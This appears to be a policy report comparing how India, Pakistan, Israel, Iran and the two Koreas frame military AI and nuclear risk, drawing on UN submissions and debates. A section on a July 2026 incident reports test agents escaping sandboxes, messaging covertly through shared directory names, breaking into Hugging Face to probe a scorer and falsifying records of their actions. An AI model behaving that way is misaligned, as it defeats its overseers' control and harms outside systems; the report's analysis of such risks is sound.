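# How security communities in India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the Koreas frame AI risk

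## The countries, their nuclear weapons and the kinds of AI risk at issue

India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and North and South Korea are three pairs of hostile states, each with at least one nuclear-armed member. Each country's security community consists of the officials, officers, think-tank analysts and academics who shape its debate on defence and nuclear policy. (In international relations theory, the same term means a group of states that no longer expect to fight one another.) These people now have to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the rivalries they manage. Some of the dangers they discuss are familiar ones that AI could speed up, such as a crisis escalating beyond leaders' control. It is much less clear how they view the risk that AI systems themselves could escape human control, which is a large part of the AI debate in the United States and Britain.

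The rivalries are active. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The countries in this report, except South Korea, were involved in four of the six: India fought Pakistan, Pakistan fought Afghanistan, Israel and the United States fought Iran, and North Korea fought alongside Russia against Ukraine.

### Who has nuclear weapons

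India and Pakistan are declared nuclear powers, and both tested weapons in May 1998. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that India had about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026. Israel probably has around 90 but does not publicly acknowledge any. North Korea declares its weapons and has promised to expand them "exponentially". It has probably assembled about 60 and has enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) for at least 90 in all. Iran and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, but South Korea relies on its alliance with the United States for nuclear protection.

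Together the four arsenals come to roughly 510 warheads, about 4% of the world's total. Russia and the United States hold almost 86%.

Iran's position is the least settled. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. The agency cannot verify what has happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

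Iranians are openly arguing about the country's nuclear policy. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covers a parliamentary debate in November about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Gulf News' *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine* summarises an interview later that month in which the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the doctrine had not changed. Iranian officials also still cite a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by the former supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests that Araghchi's tone had changed two weeks after the interview. Iran has no nuclear weapons as of early December 2026, but that may soon change.

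Iran and South Korea matter to the nuclear question because Israeli planners think about Iran, and North Korean planners think about South Korea and its American ally. Neither debate makes much sense if the other side is left out.

Diplomats and scholars often call countries like these "middle powers", meaning states that lack the global reach of the United States or China but can still influence their own region and international negotiations. The label is loose, since India's ambitions go well beyond it and North Korea qualifies much more for its weapons than for its economy. Britain and France are also nuclear-armed middle powers, and France, with about 290 warheads, has a larger arsenal than India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. But they lie outside South Asia, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula, and their nuclear debates focus on Russia and the Atlantic alliance.

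### Five threat models

A threat model describes what could go wrong, the steps that would lead to it, and who or what would cause it. Five threat models cover most of the AI risks at issue here.

| Threat model | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Faster escalation between nuclear rivals | AI speeds up detection, targeting and strike planning → leaders have less time to check a warning, or fear losing their weapons → one side strikes early |
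| Delegation of force decisions | People hand decisions about using weapons to machines, or approve machine advice without real judgement → an error in the data or the software turns into an attack |
| AI-made disinformation in a crisis | Someone circulates a forged video, order or report → leaders or the public believe it → a government retaliates for something that never happened |
| Dependence on foreign technology | A country runs its forces on foreign chips, models or cloud services → the supplier or its government cuts them off, spies through them or tampers with them → the forces fail, or the country gives way to pressure |
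| Loss of control | An AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators → they cannot correct or stop it → it does harm that nobody ordered |

Escalation is the risk best supported by recent events. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda regard sudden escalation to the nuclear level as a lasting danger in the region. Part of the danger comes from missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which India, Pakistan and North Korea all field. A state under attack may be unable to tell which kind of warhead is coming. It may also mistake a raid on a conventional missile unit for a counterforce strike, an attack aimed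 at its nuclear weapons or their command system.

None of this requires AI, but AI could make it worse by leaving less time to work out what is happening or by making hidden launchers easier to find. Either change would weaken strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first. Slow procedures offer some protection. India has long appeared to store its warheads apart from their launchers, which would delay their use. That may be changing, as Kristensen and Korda estimate that India may have begun to send a few warheads to sea on a single submarine.

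Militaries usually delegate decisions to AI through decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends actions to commanders. Commanders formally decide, but they may defer to the software because of automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output more than it deserves. There is little evidence of such delegation for nuclear weapons themselves. AI now contributes to many systems of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, carry orders and govern the use of the weapons. Given how secret these systems are, Kristensen and Korda assume that AI is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis. Their assumption does not cover conventional war, and a conventional strike on the wrong base is one of the likelier ways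 for a nuclear crisis to begin.

With disinformation, the AI may work exactly as its user intends, and the culprit is a person or a rival government. Forgeries would enter information channels that are already poor. In SIPRI's summary of its yearbook, Matt Korda doubts that leaders of authoritarian nuclear states will receive accurate data in a crisis. Dependence on foreign technology is more a political danger than a technical one, because the threat comes from the supplier or its government. These categories overlap. For example, a targeting system bought abroad that recommends strikes faster than an army's staff can check them raises three of the five worries.

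### Two meanings of human control

Suppose an air force uses software to identify enemy missile launchers, and an officer must approve each target. In one case, the software works as its designers intended, but it sends the officer two hundred targets an hour and the officer approves them all. In another, the officer reads every recommendation carefully and rejects most of them, and the software, built to maximise the number of launchers destroyed, bypasses the approval step.

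A general who promises to "keep humans in control" could be referring to either of two risks. The first is delegation of force decisions, as when an overworked officer leaves the decision to software. More staff, more time and a firm rule that a person must decide would help that officer. The second is loss of control, as when software evades a person's refusal. The same measures would not help there, because a person did decide.

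Specialists add to the confusion by using "loss of control" in more than one sense. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, describes a state in which a system exceeds its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The paper also reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between "active" loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, intentionally or not, and "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It also quotes *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which lists armed forces' growing dependence on automation among the routes to loss of control.

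Passive loss of control is very close to delegation, and a country's security community may discuss it at length without mentioning active loss of control. Using one label for both would hide that difference, so "loss of control" is best kept for the active kind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could point to experiments and scattered incidents in which AI systems had deceived their operators or resisted shutdown, but they wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. Five months later, there was a case that people could debate as possible evidence.

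In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise requires an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards but in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents still communicated by writing messages into the directory names of a software repository that the sandboxes shared, and they reached the internet by exploiting the same repository to send requests on their behalf.

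The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Others got their own code to run on the company's servers and spread from there.

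The agents broke in only to find out how the automated scorer worked, which they hoped other test runs stored at Hugging Face would reveal. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to solve. They had found a shortcut for producing the flags, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have helped them.

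Two of METR's findings bear directly on control. Agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. They also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained these falsifications, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

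The incident is best described as a temporary loss of control that ended once people noticed it. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The agents acted against their developer's intentions. It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped them, because for days nobody with the authority to do so understood what was happening. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn of its significance. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, the day they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI then began shutting down the test runs.

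A sceptic can fairly reply that a hacking exercise with weakened safeguards is likely to produce hacking. The inquiry was also limited. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how much further the agents would have gone. The five-level warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed in February does not settle how serious the July incident was. The incident began as a test, and behaviour confined to controlled tests belongs at level 1, but it ended with concealment, several warning signs in one case and measurable harm, which are marks of level 4.

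The incident involved no weapons, but two details should interest a defence ministry. Isolation failed through a routine shared service of a kind that closed networks also need. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If one of two nuclear-armed neighbours found an unexplained intrusion in a military network, it would readily suspect the other, and four days is a long time in a crisis. Loss of control over AI could therefore contribute to escalation even if AI had no role in launch decisions.

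### How far to trust what they say

Some sources on what these security communities think are better evidence than others. Official statements and votes on UN resolutions commit a government, at least on paper, but diplomats write them with rivals in mind and often keep them vague. A doctrine or procurement plan is better evidence of what armed forces intend to do. An article in a service journal shows only that one officer holds a view and that an editor agreed to publish it. Think-tank analysts write more freely, and some are close enough to a ministry to test its ideas in public, though it is seldom easy to tell which. Academics usually argue most fully but have the least influence on policy, so ten papers on loss of control by university researchers would show less about a state's position than one paragraph in a military doctrine.

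Language also distorts the comparison between these countries. Indian and Pakistani strategists publish a great deal in English, whereas much of the Israeli, Iranian and South Korean debate takes place in Hebrew, Persian and Korean. South Asia can look more worried about AI simply because outsiders can read more of what its strategists write. In North Korea, the state controls what citizens publish, and no independent debate is visible from abroad.

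Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons, so its officials can hardly discuss in public how AI might affect command of them, whatever they say in private. Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed states in general are becoming less open about their arsenals, and even the warhead numbers are outside estimates. Officials may also be silent about a risk because they don't understand it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran two crisis exercises that included a loss of control and found a gap in understanding of what one would entail. The date of a statement also matters, because an analyst who called the danger speculative in 2024 had not seen the events of July 2026 and might write differently now. Expressions of alarm need the same caution, because a government that is behind in a technology has its own reasons to call for restraint.

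## What five governments told the United Nations about military AI

In February 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked every member state the same question about military AI. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and South Korea all answered within two months. Their answers allow an unusually fair comparison, because governments usually talk about AI on different occasions and to different audiences.

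UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), invited views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI creates for international peace and security. It asked states to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision and which have their own UN talks. The resolution's preamble mentions the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of AI to non-state groups. It also mentions a benefit, better compliance with international humanitarian law, the laws of war. Because governments had this text when they replied, the points they added or left out are more informative than the ones they repeated.

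The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) reproduces the replies of the 31 member states that answered by 11 April 2025. North Korea is not among them. The disarmament office posts later replies on its website, so a late answer remains possible. More than 160 other governments, including the United States, also missed the deadline, so little can be inferred about North Korea in particular.

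South Korea gave the longest of the five answers, followed by Pakistan. India's *UNSG Submission* and the replies from Israel and Iran each fill little more than a page.

| | Risks named | Benefits claimed | Nuclear weapons mentioned? | Preferred forum | Binding law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Nuclear miscalculation, false confidence in counterforce strikes, too little time to decide, automation bias, lower threshold for war, faulty or hacked warning systems, proliferation | Operational efficiency; peaceful uses for development | Yes, as the first topic | UN disarmament bodies, with the work divided among them | Yes, a ban on autonomous weapons without human control |
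| India | "Ethical, legal and security challenges", without examples | Better compliance with the laws of war; less poverty | No | None named | No position; wants "appropriate" regulation of uses |
| Israel | "Potential risks", without examples | Better compliance with the laws of war | No | A US-led political declaration, plus inclusive multilateral talks | Not mentioned; wants an incremental approach |
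| Iran | An "AI divide" between states, unregulated competition, politicised rules | Peaceful benefits, including for armed forces | No | The UN, by consensus | Yes, in preference to political commitments |
| South Korea | Opaque software, outputs that deviate from their purpose, automation bias, escalation, disinformation, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Better compliance with the laws of war, peacekeeping, arms-control verification, fewer miscalculations | Yes, on human control of their use | International summits on military AI, with UN talks in parallel | Premature |

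### Pakistan's nuclear worries

Pakistan starts with nuclear weapons and comes to law and ethics much later. It argues that deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political judgement. Leaders hold back from attacking because they can imagine how the other side's leaders would react. Pakistan argues that if software takes over part of this reasoning, automated or accidental escalation becomes more likely.

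Pakistan applies the same reasoning to conventional forces. It says automatic responses during a crisis could worsen "conventional-nuclear entanglement", the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces that can make a conventional raid look like an attack on nuclear forces.

The most specific warning, from Pakistan, is about counterforce strikes. A state that wants to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike must know where nearly all of them are. AI can combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals into a map of likely launcher positions, but the map may look more certain than it is. A government that trusts it could attack, miss some of the launchers and face retaliation from the rest. Pakistan calls this danger a "false sense of confidence". An accurate map would threaten Pakistan at least as much, because its deterrent relies on India being unable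 to find its launchers. Saying so would draw attention to a weakness, which may be why Pakistan's reply focuses on overconfidence.

Pakistan does not name India, but its references to regions with tense nuclear relations leave little doubt that it means India. It replied before the fighting of May 2025, so the warning was not a reaction to India's strikes on Pakistani bases. The warning does suit Pakistan's interests, because Pakistan has weaker conventional forces and a smaller technology industry than India and would gain from rules that slowed both countries down.

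Pakistan also warns that hackers could corrupt the data behind an early-warning system, or the system could malfunction, and either might start a war. Software that performs well in tests may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Commanders might blame the machine for an unlawful attack, which would complicate a war crimes investigation. Pakistan's proposals for several UN bodies include a commitment to keep human judgement in decisions on using nuclear weapons.

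### What Pakistan means by "loss of human agency"

The three paragraphs under Pakistan's heading "Operational risks – Loss of human agency" do not discuss systems that escape their operators, as a reader familiar with the Western debate on AI safety might expect them to.

The first says that fighting at "machine speed" leaves people little time to decide and diplomats little time to intervene. The second warns that automation bias could lead commanders to neglect their own intuition and caution. The third says that the efficiency and advantage expected from AI will make governments more willing to use it, which lowers the threshold for armed conflict.

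In all three cases the software could be working as its designers intended. The failure comes from people who have too little time, trust the machine too much or are too willing to use it. Pakistan does not describe a system that evades its operators, so its heading belongs with the delegation of decisions to use force.

Two other passages come closer to loss of control. Pakistan warns that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, may produce unpredictable results. It treats this as a problem of reliability and accountability, and does not consider whether operators could still switch the system off. Pakistan also warns that "completely eliminating human control" in a crisis could make the size and length of a conflict hard to control. In that passage, people choose to remove human control and then lose control of the war, rather than of the AI system.

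### India and Israel on stigma

India and Israel, both strong technology producers with active militaries, sent replies with much in common. India writes that "stigmatization of technology should be avoided", and Israel writes that AI technologies "should not be negatively stigmatized". Both add that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war.

Neither explains how. South Korea makes the same claim and explains that better surveillance and analysis could help an army tell combatants from civilians, estimate the harm an attack would cause to people nearby, and take precautions in time. That is plausible if the army uses the extra information to be more careful. But an army could also use it to attack more targets in the same time, which might increase the harm to civilians. None of the three governments offers evidence about which happens in practice.

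India's second reason for objecting to stigma is that it wants to protect its access to technology. It wants any regulation to cover the uses of military AI, not "the technology and its constituent components", and insists that nobody should restrict access to technology for development. A rule on components could restrict chips or models that India needs for civilian purposes. This position expresses the worry about dependence on foreign technology in diplomatic language, although India does not mention reliance on any particular supplier.

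India says little about risk. It acknowledges "ethical, legal and security challenges" but gives no examples. It calls human judgement and oversight essential, and says it is developing a framework to evaluate trustworthy AI in defence, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Reliability and safety could include whether a system obeys its operators, but India does not say so. It also does not mention nuclear weapons in its reply, which is about AI and international peace, although it and two of its neighbours have them.

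Israel's silence about nuclear weapons is easier to explain because it does not acknowledge having any. Israel also names no specific danger of AI. It begins by noting that the concept of AI is open to several interpretations, and it asks for a professional, "non-politicized" discussion. Its suggestions include legal reviews, care by the personnel who develop and use the systems, and oversight by senior officials where the consequences could be serious. It also wants militaries to operate AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

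These are sensible duties for people. They would do little to protect against loss of control as defined here, because a chain of command only works if the system at the end of it carries out orders. Israel may well have thought about this problem, as its armed forces use AI heavily. But its reply does not describe how AI might fail, so readers cannot tell from it whether Israeli officials worry about software that does not follow orders, overworked officers or neither.

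### Iran wants "peaceful" AI and binding rules

Iran's argument is mostly about who makes the rules. Iran strongly objects to the phrase "responsible application", which the resolution uses throughout, because it finds the term abstract and open to politicised interpretation. It proposes "peaceful application" instead.

The objection has some force, because calling a use of AI responsible requires someone to judge the user, and Iran expects its adversaries to do the judging. But "peaceful" is hardly more exact. Iran says armed forces can also benefit peacefully from AI "under proper circumstances", but does not say what those are. A missile defence system could count as peaceful or not depending on who describes it.

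Iran also has the clearest preference of the five for legally binding arrangements over norms and political declarations. But it thinks it is too early to say that international law, including the laws of war, fully applies to AI, whereas Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law does apply. Iran reasons that a new technology may require the law to evolve. That is a respectable legal view, but Iran wants the new rules to come from a UN process based on consensus, in which any state can block agreement. Until such a process succeeded, Iran would accept fewer legal limits on military AI than most other governments do.

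In its reply, Iran mentions only dangers that come from other people, and does not suggest that an AI system could itself act against its developers. It worries that the "digital divide" between rich and poor countries will become an AI divide, and that state and non-state actors are pursuing rival plans without regulation. It notes the leading role of non-state actors, presumably technology companies, and concludes that states must keep the authority to regulate them.

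### South Korea's answer to its own question

South Korea, which had led the work on resolution 79/239 with the Netherlands, was answering a question it had helped to write. Its reply begins with the benefits of AI. South Korea says AI could help monitor ceasefires, and it was already testing a "smart camp" for its peacekeepers in South Sudan. AI could also help the International Atomic Energy Agency spot unusual patterns in its data and help investigators uncover attempts to evade sanctions. South Korea does not mention North Korea here, but North Korea's weapons programme is an obvious case for both uses.

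South Korea and Pakistan disagree about how AI would affect escalation. South Korea argues that AI could reduce miscalculation and unintended escalation by improving analysis of other states' actions and helping governments "detect and respond proactively". North Korean planners would probably find the phrase "respond proactively" alarming. Pakistan fears that the same kind of analysis would tempt a state to strike first. Both could be right, depending on how accurate the analysis is and what the government receiving it intends to do.

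South Korea's list of risks is nearly as broad as Pakistan's. Of the five governments, only South Korea warns about AI-driven disinformation or about AI helping to develop new chemical and biological weapons, and it blames both on "irresponsible actors" who misuse AI. It also discusses automation bias and poorly trained personnel, which could lead to miscalculation in a conflict.

South Korea comes closest of the five governments to describing loss of control. It warns that flaws and biases in data, algorithms or system design can cause "malfunctions or outputs that deviate from intended objectives". This meets the first half of the definition, that a system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators, but not the second, that they cannot correct or stop it. South Korea's remedies are testing, training, monitoring and software that people can understand, all of which depend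 on operators staying in charge and being able to fix the problems they find.

South Korea wants human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. Some nuclear-armed states have made a commitment in the same words. "Informing" could cover the analysis of a warning as well as the order to launch. Yet South Korea opposes binding law for now because states do not agree on what responsible military AI is, and it warns that too much attention to risk could stifle innovation. It would rather continue the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of which it hosted in Seoul in 2024, alongside work at the UN.

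### How the question limited the answers

None of the five governments described loss of control in full, partly because the UN asked only about military AI. The General Assembly stated that its resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Private companies develop the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and sell them mainly to civilians, so a government worried about a company losing control of one had no obvious place to say so. The break-in at Hugging Face happened later, but it would also have fallen outside the UN's question because it began with a company testing its own product.

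The request to focus on areas other than autonomous weapons narrowed the answers further, because a weapon that chooses its own targets is the most obvious military example of a machine that might do something nobody ordered. Pakistan discussed autonomous weapons anyway, but only to call for a ban on those that lack human control or cannot comply with the laws of war.

This explanation has limits. The resolution covers the whole life of a military system, from early design to decommissioning, so an army that doubted it could shut down its own software was free to say so. Other governments came somewhat closer to the subject when answering the same question. The UN Secretary-General reports that several states were concerned about the use of civilian AI, such as generative models, in conflicts. His summary also lists "loss of human control" among the general concerns and "unintended behaviour"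 among the technical ones, without attributing either to particular countries.

The five replies are therefore weak evidence of what these governments thought about frontier models in early 2025. They are better evidence of the problems the governments expected with their own and their rivals' military systems, mainly haste, misplaced trust, bad data and misuse.

### The Security Council debate of September 2025

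On 24 September 2025, South Korea used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold a broader debate on AI and international peace and security, which included civilian AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. He added that scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions, and he named loss of human control as one of the main risks.

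South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, partly took it up. He borrowed a comparison from another computer scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, who likens today's AI to a very cute tiger cub. Lee told the Council that the cub might grow into "a predator that devours us" or into a beloved companion like the tiger in the film *KPop Demon Hunters*. This is only one image in a speech, but it goes well beyond his government's formal position in its written reply five months earlier, which treats military AI as equipment that can malfunction.

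Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that in the May war with India, a nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads against another nuclear-armed state. He thought this showed the dangers of AI. It is weaker evidence than he suggested, because such missiles were dangerous in a crisis before militaries adopted AI. Asif then repeated two points from Pakistan's written reply, that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy.

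India answered the next day. Sibi George, a senior official at its foreign ministry, again warned against stigmatising technology and restricting access to it, in almost the same words as the written reply. India now said that it "has developed" its framework for trustworthy AI in defence, which it was still developing in the spring. George added an attack on Pakistan. In the UN's automatic transcript, *Open debate of the Security Council*, he accuses a neighbouring country of having sponsored terrorism for decades "under the nuclear overhang". That phrase was his only reference to nuclear weapons, and he did not mention AI in nuclear command. He also said that responsible conduct should apply to all of a state's policies. The list of speakers in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows that Pakistan spoke again at the end of the debate.

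Other countries' speeches showed that speakers were free to raise loss of control. Guatemala suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that repeatedly improves itself or copies itself without permission. The foreign minister of Belarus quoted his president's warning that self-teaching AI could doom humankind if it escaped control. The United States dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangers progress. George did not discuss loss of control, and neither did Asif in the passages that the UN's press release reports. The wording of resolution 79/239 could not have prevented them from raising it here. The more likely reasons are that each had only a few minutes to speak and was more concerned about the other's country than about a danger that might be years away.

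### Geneva, June 2026, and what followed

The resolution's follow-up talks, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting devoted to AI across the military domain. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the discussion was mostly about conventional war. Participants had a recent example in the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets and which American forces had used in that year's air strikes on Iran. Many speakers argued that such systems speed up decisions, leave less time for informed judgement and multiply the effects of errors. Some also raised AI in nuclear command, and numerous participants insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

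The states at the meeting could not agree on what to do. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. South Korea, which had helped convene the meeting, again preferred to move slowly. Its ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering possible next steps for the General Assembly.

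India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human judgement must remain throughout the life of a system, NDTV reports. This is firmer than India's written reply, though it still concerns what people delegate to machines. A rule that people stay responsible helps a court decide whom to hold to account, but it does not help an operator whose system will not stop.

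Singh also claimed that the written replies showed "universal agreement" that the laws of war apply to military AI, but Iran's reply had called it premature to say that they fully apply. He was more accurate in saying that states were divided over which forum should make the rules. India fears that too many parallel processes will produce competing rulebooks, and Pakistan made the same complaint in 2025, so the two rivals agree that negotiations should centre on established multilateral bodies. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, see the Geneva talks as a possible start for a single, permanent forum, but they expect the fragmented existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

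The Geneva meeting ended a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Bengio briefed the ambassadors again, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told them AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating.

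Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan's commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke at that meeting. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) lists his main points as human control, misinformation, cyberattacks and the exclusion of poorer countries. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) highlights his warning that AI must not become "another facet" of the arms race. "Human control over AI" could refer to runaway agents, especially since the meeting was about them. But the other dangers Dar listed come from people who misuse AI or keep it for themselves, much like those in his government's earlier statements.

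Two months later, India and Pakistan returned to the subject at the UN. Pakistan demanded that nuclear weapons remain under human control and warned that military AI leaves less time for judgement and makes unintended escalation more likely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026). It made the demand at the Security Council, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). India wanted human judgement and oversight to remain central when armed forces use AI, webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026) reports. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026), India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, also said that AI and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises. India had not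 claimed this benefit in its 2025 reply. Pakistan's warnings closely match its written answer of early 2025, even though the events of the summer had given it a new danger to raise.

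## India: technological dependence, rivalry with China, and a small debate on loss of control

At the United Nations, Indian diplomats speak in general terms about human judgement and more firmly about access to technology. The debate at home has similar priorities. Indian strategists worry about falling behind China and Pakistan and about relying on foreign chips and models, while the ministries that make AI policy mostly want to use the technology for development. Early in 2026, a handful of authors with good connections in New Delhi warned that AI systems could escape human control, but they had few allies at the time. By October, India's cybersecurity agency was reporting that AI agents had broken into Indian organisations during tests that went wrong.

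### Two nuclear-armed rivals

India has to plan for war with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Its troops clashed with China's in the Galwan Valley in 2020, and it fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think tank, cite both conflicts in ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) and conclude that India must keep pace with its adversaries.

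Patil and Rawat see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command, control and communications in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep the weapons under their own control and India's defence AI sector is still at an early stage. The second reason may not last, because the sector could mature within a few years. Political control may well last, but it does not keep AI out of the steps before a decision, such as judging whether a radar warning is real. Patil and Rawat think AI could improve early warning and reduce false alarms.

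Their evidence is thin, probably unavoidably. They note that states disclose little about how far they have integrated AI into their nuclear systems. They infer India's restraint from its lack of concrete plans and from the five principles for trustworthy military AI it has presented at the UN.

The same article ends with a warning against too much restraint. Patil and Rawat argue that the rapid adoption of AI in Ukraine and the Middle East means India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity". They want India to upgrade its nuclear command systems so it could still retaliate after an attack, but do not say whether the upgrade should include AI. The restraint they describe therefore depends partly on what India's rivals do.

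China may matter more than Pakistan here. Patil and Rawat reproduce a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in which Chinese sources stress AI's value for early warning, command decisions, targeting and missile guidance. If China improved its targeting, India would have a reason to adapt even if Pakistan did nothing, and Pakistan would then have to respond to India. Chinese experts have also warned against trusting AI too much, as ORF points out, but Indian planners still have to prepare for what China builds.

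Patil and Rawat warn of shorter decision times, weaker human oversight and misperception in a crisis. These are risks of faster escalation and of delegating decisions about force to AI. Patil and Rawat do not discuss an AI system that resists its operators.

Senior defence figures have also used the word "control" in other senses. Air Marshal Sujeet Dharkar, a former vice chief of the Indian Air Force, compared AI with air power at a meeting in New Delhi in January 2026. According to *India's AI Gambit* (2026), Strategic Foresight Group's account of the meeting, he recommended central planning and oversight with decentralised execution, which would preserve "requisite control and coordination" among the agencies developing AI. He meant control over organisations, which could help the services avoid buying incompatible systems.

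V. K. Saraswat, a member of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, spoke at the same meeting by video. He called AI a fundamental layer of military power and said that autonomous weapons and AI-driven command leave people less time to observe, decide and act. He considered keeping a human in the loop both an ethical and a strategic matter for a sovereign state. He described dependence on other countries' algorithms as "particularly insidious".

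### Foreign chips and foreign models

India imports nearly 85% of the semiconductor chips it uses, according to an estimate in *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026), the report that was the occasion for the January meeting. Some of the supply comes from China, the rival India is trying to keep up with, and imports from there have grown by 53% over three years. By the report's count, India had 38,000 specialised AI processors in late 2025, against 110,000 in China and 850,000 in the United States. The comparison is rough because the American and Chinese figures are for high-end chips and India's may include weaker ones.

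Most Indian companies also rent their computing power and their models from abroad. Many start-ups adapt models made by OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic and run them on American cloud services. Keeping the servers in India solves only part of the problem because, as Waslekar and colleagues explain, American law can oblige an American company to hand over data it stores there.

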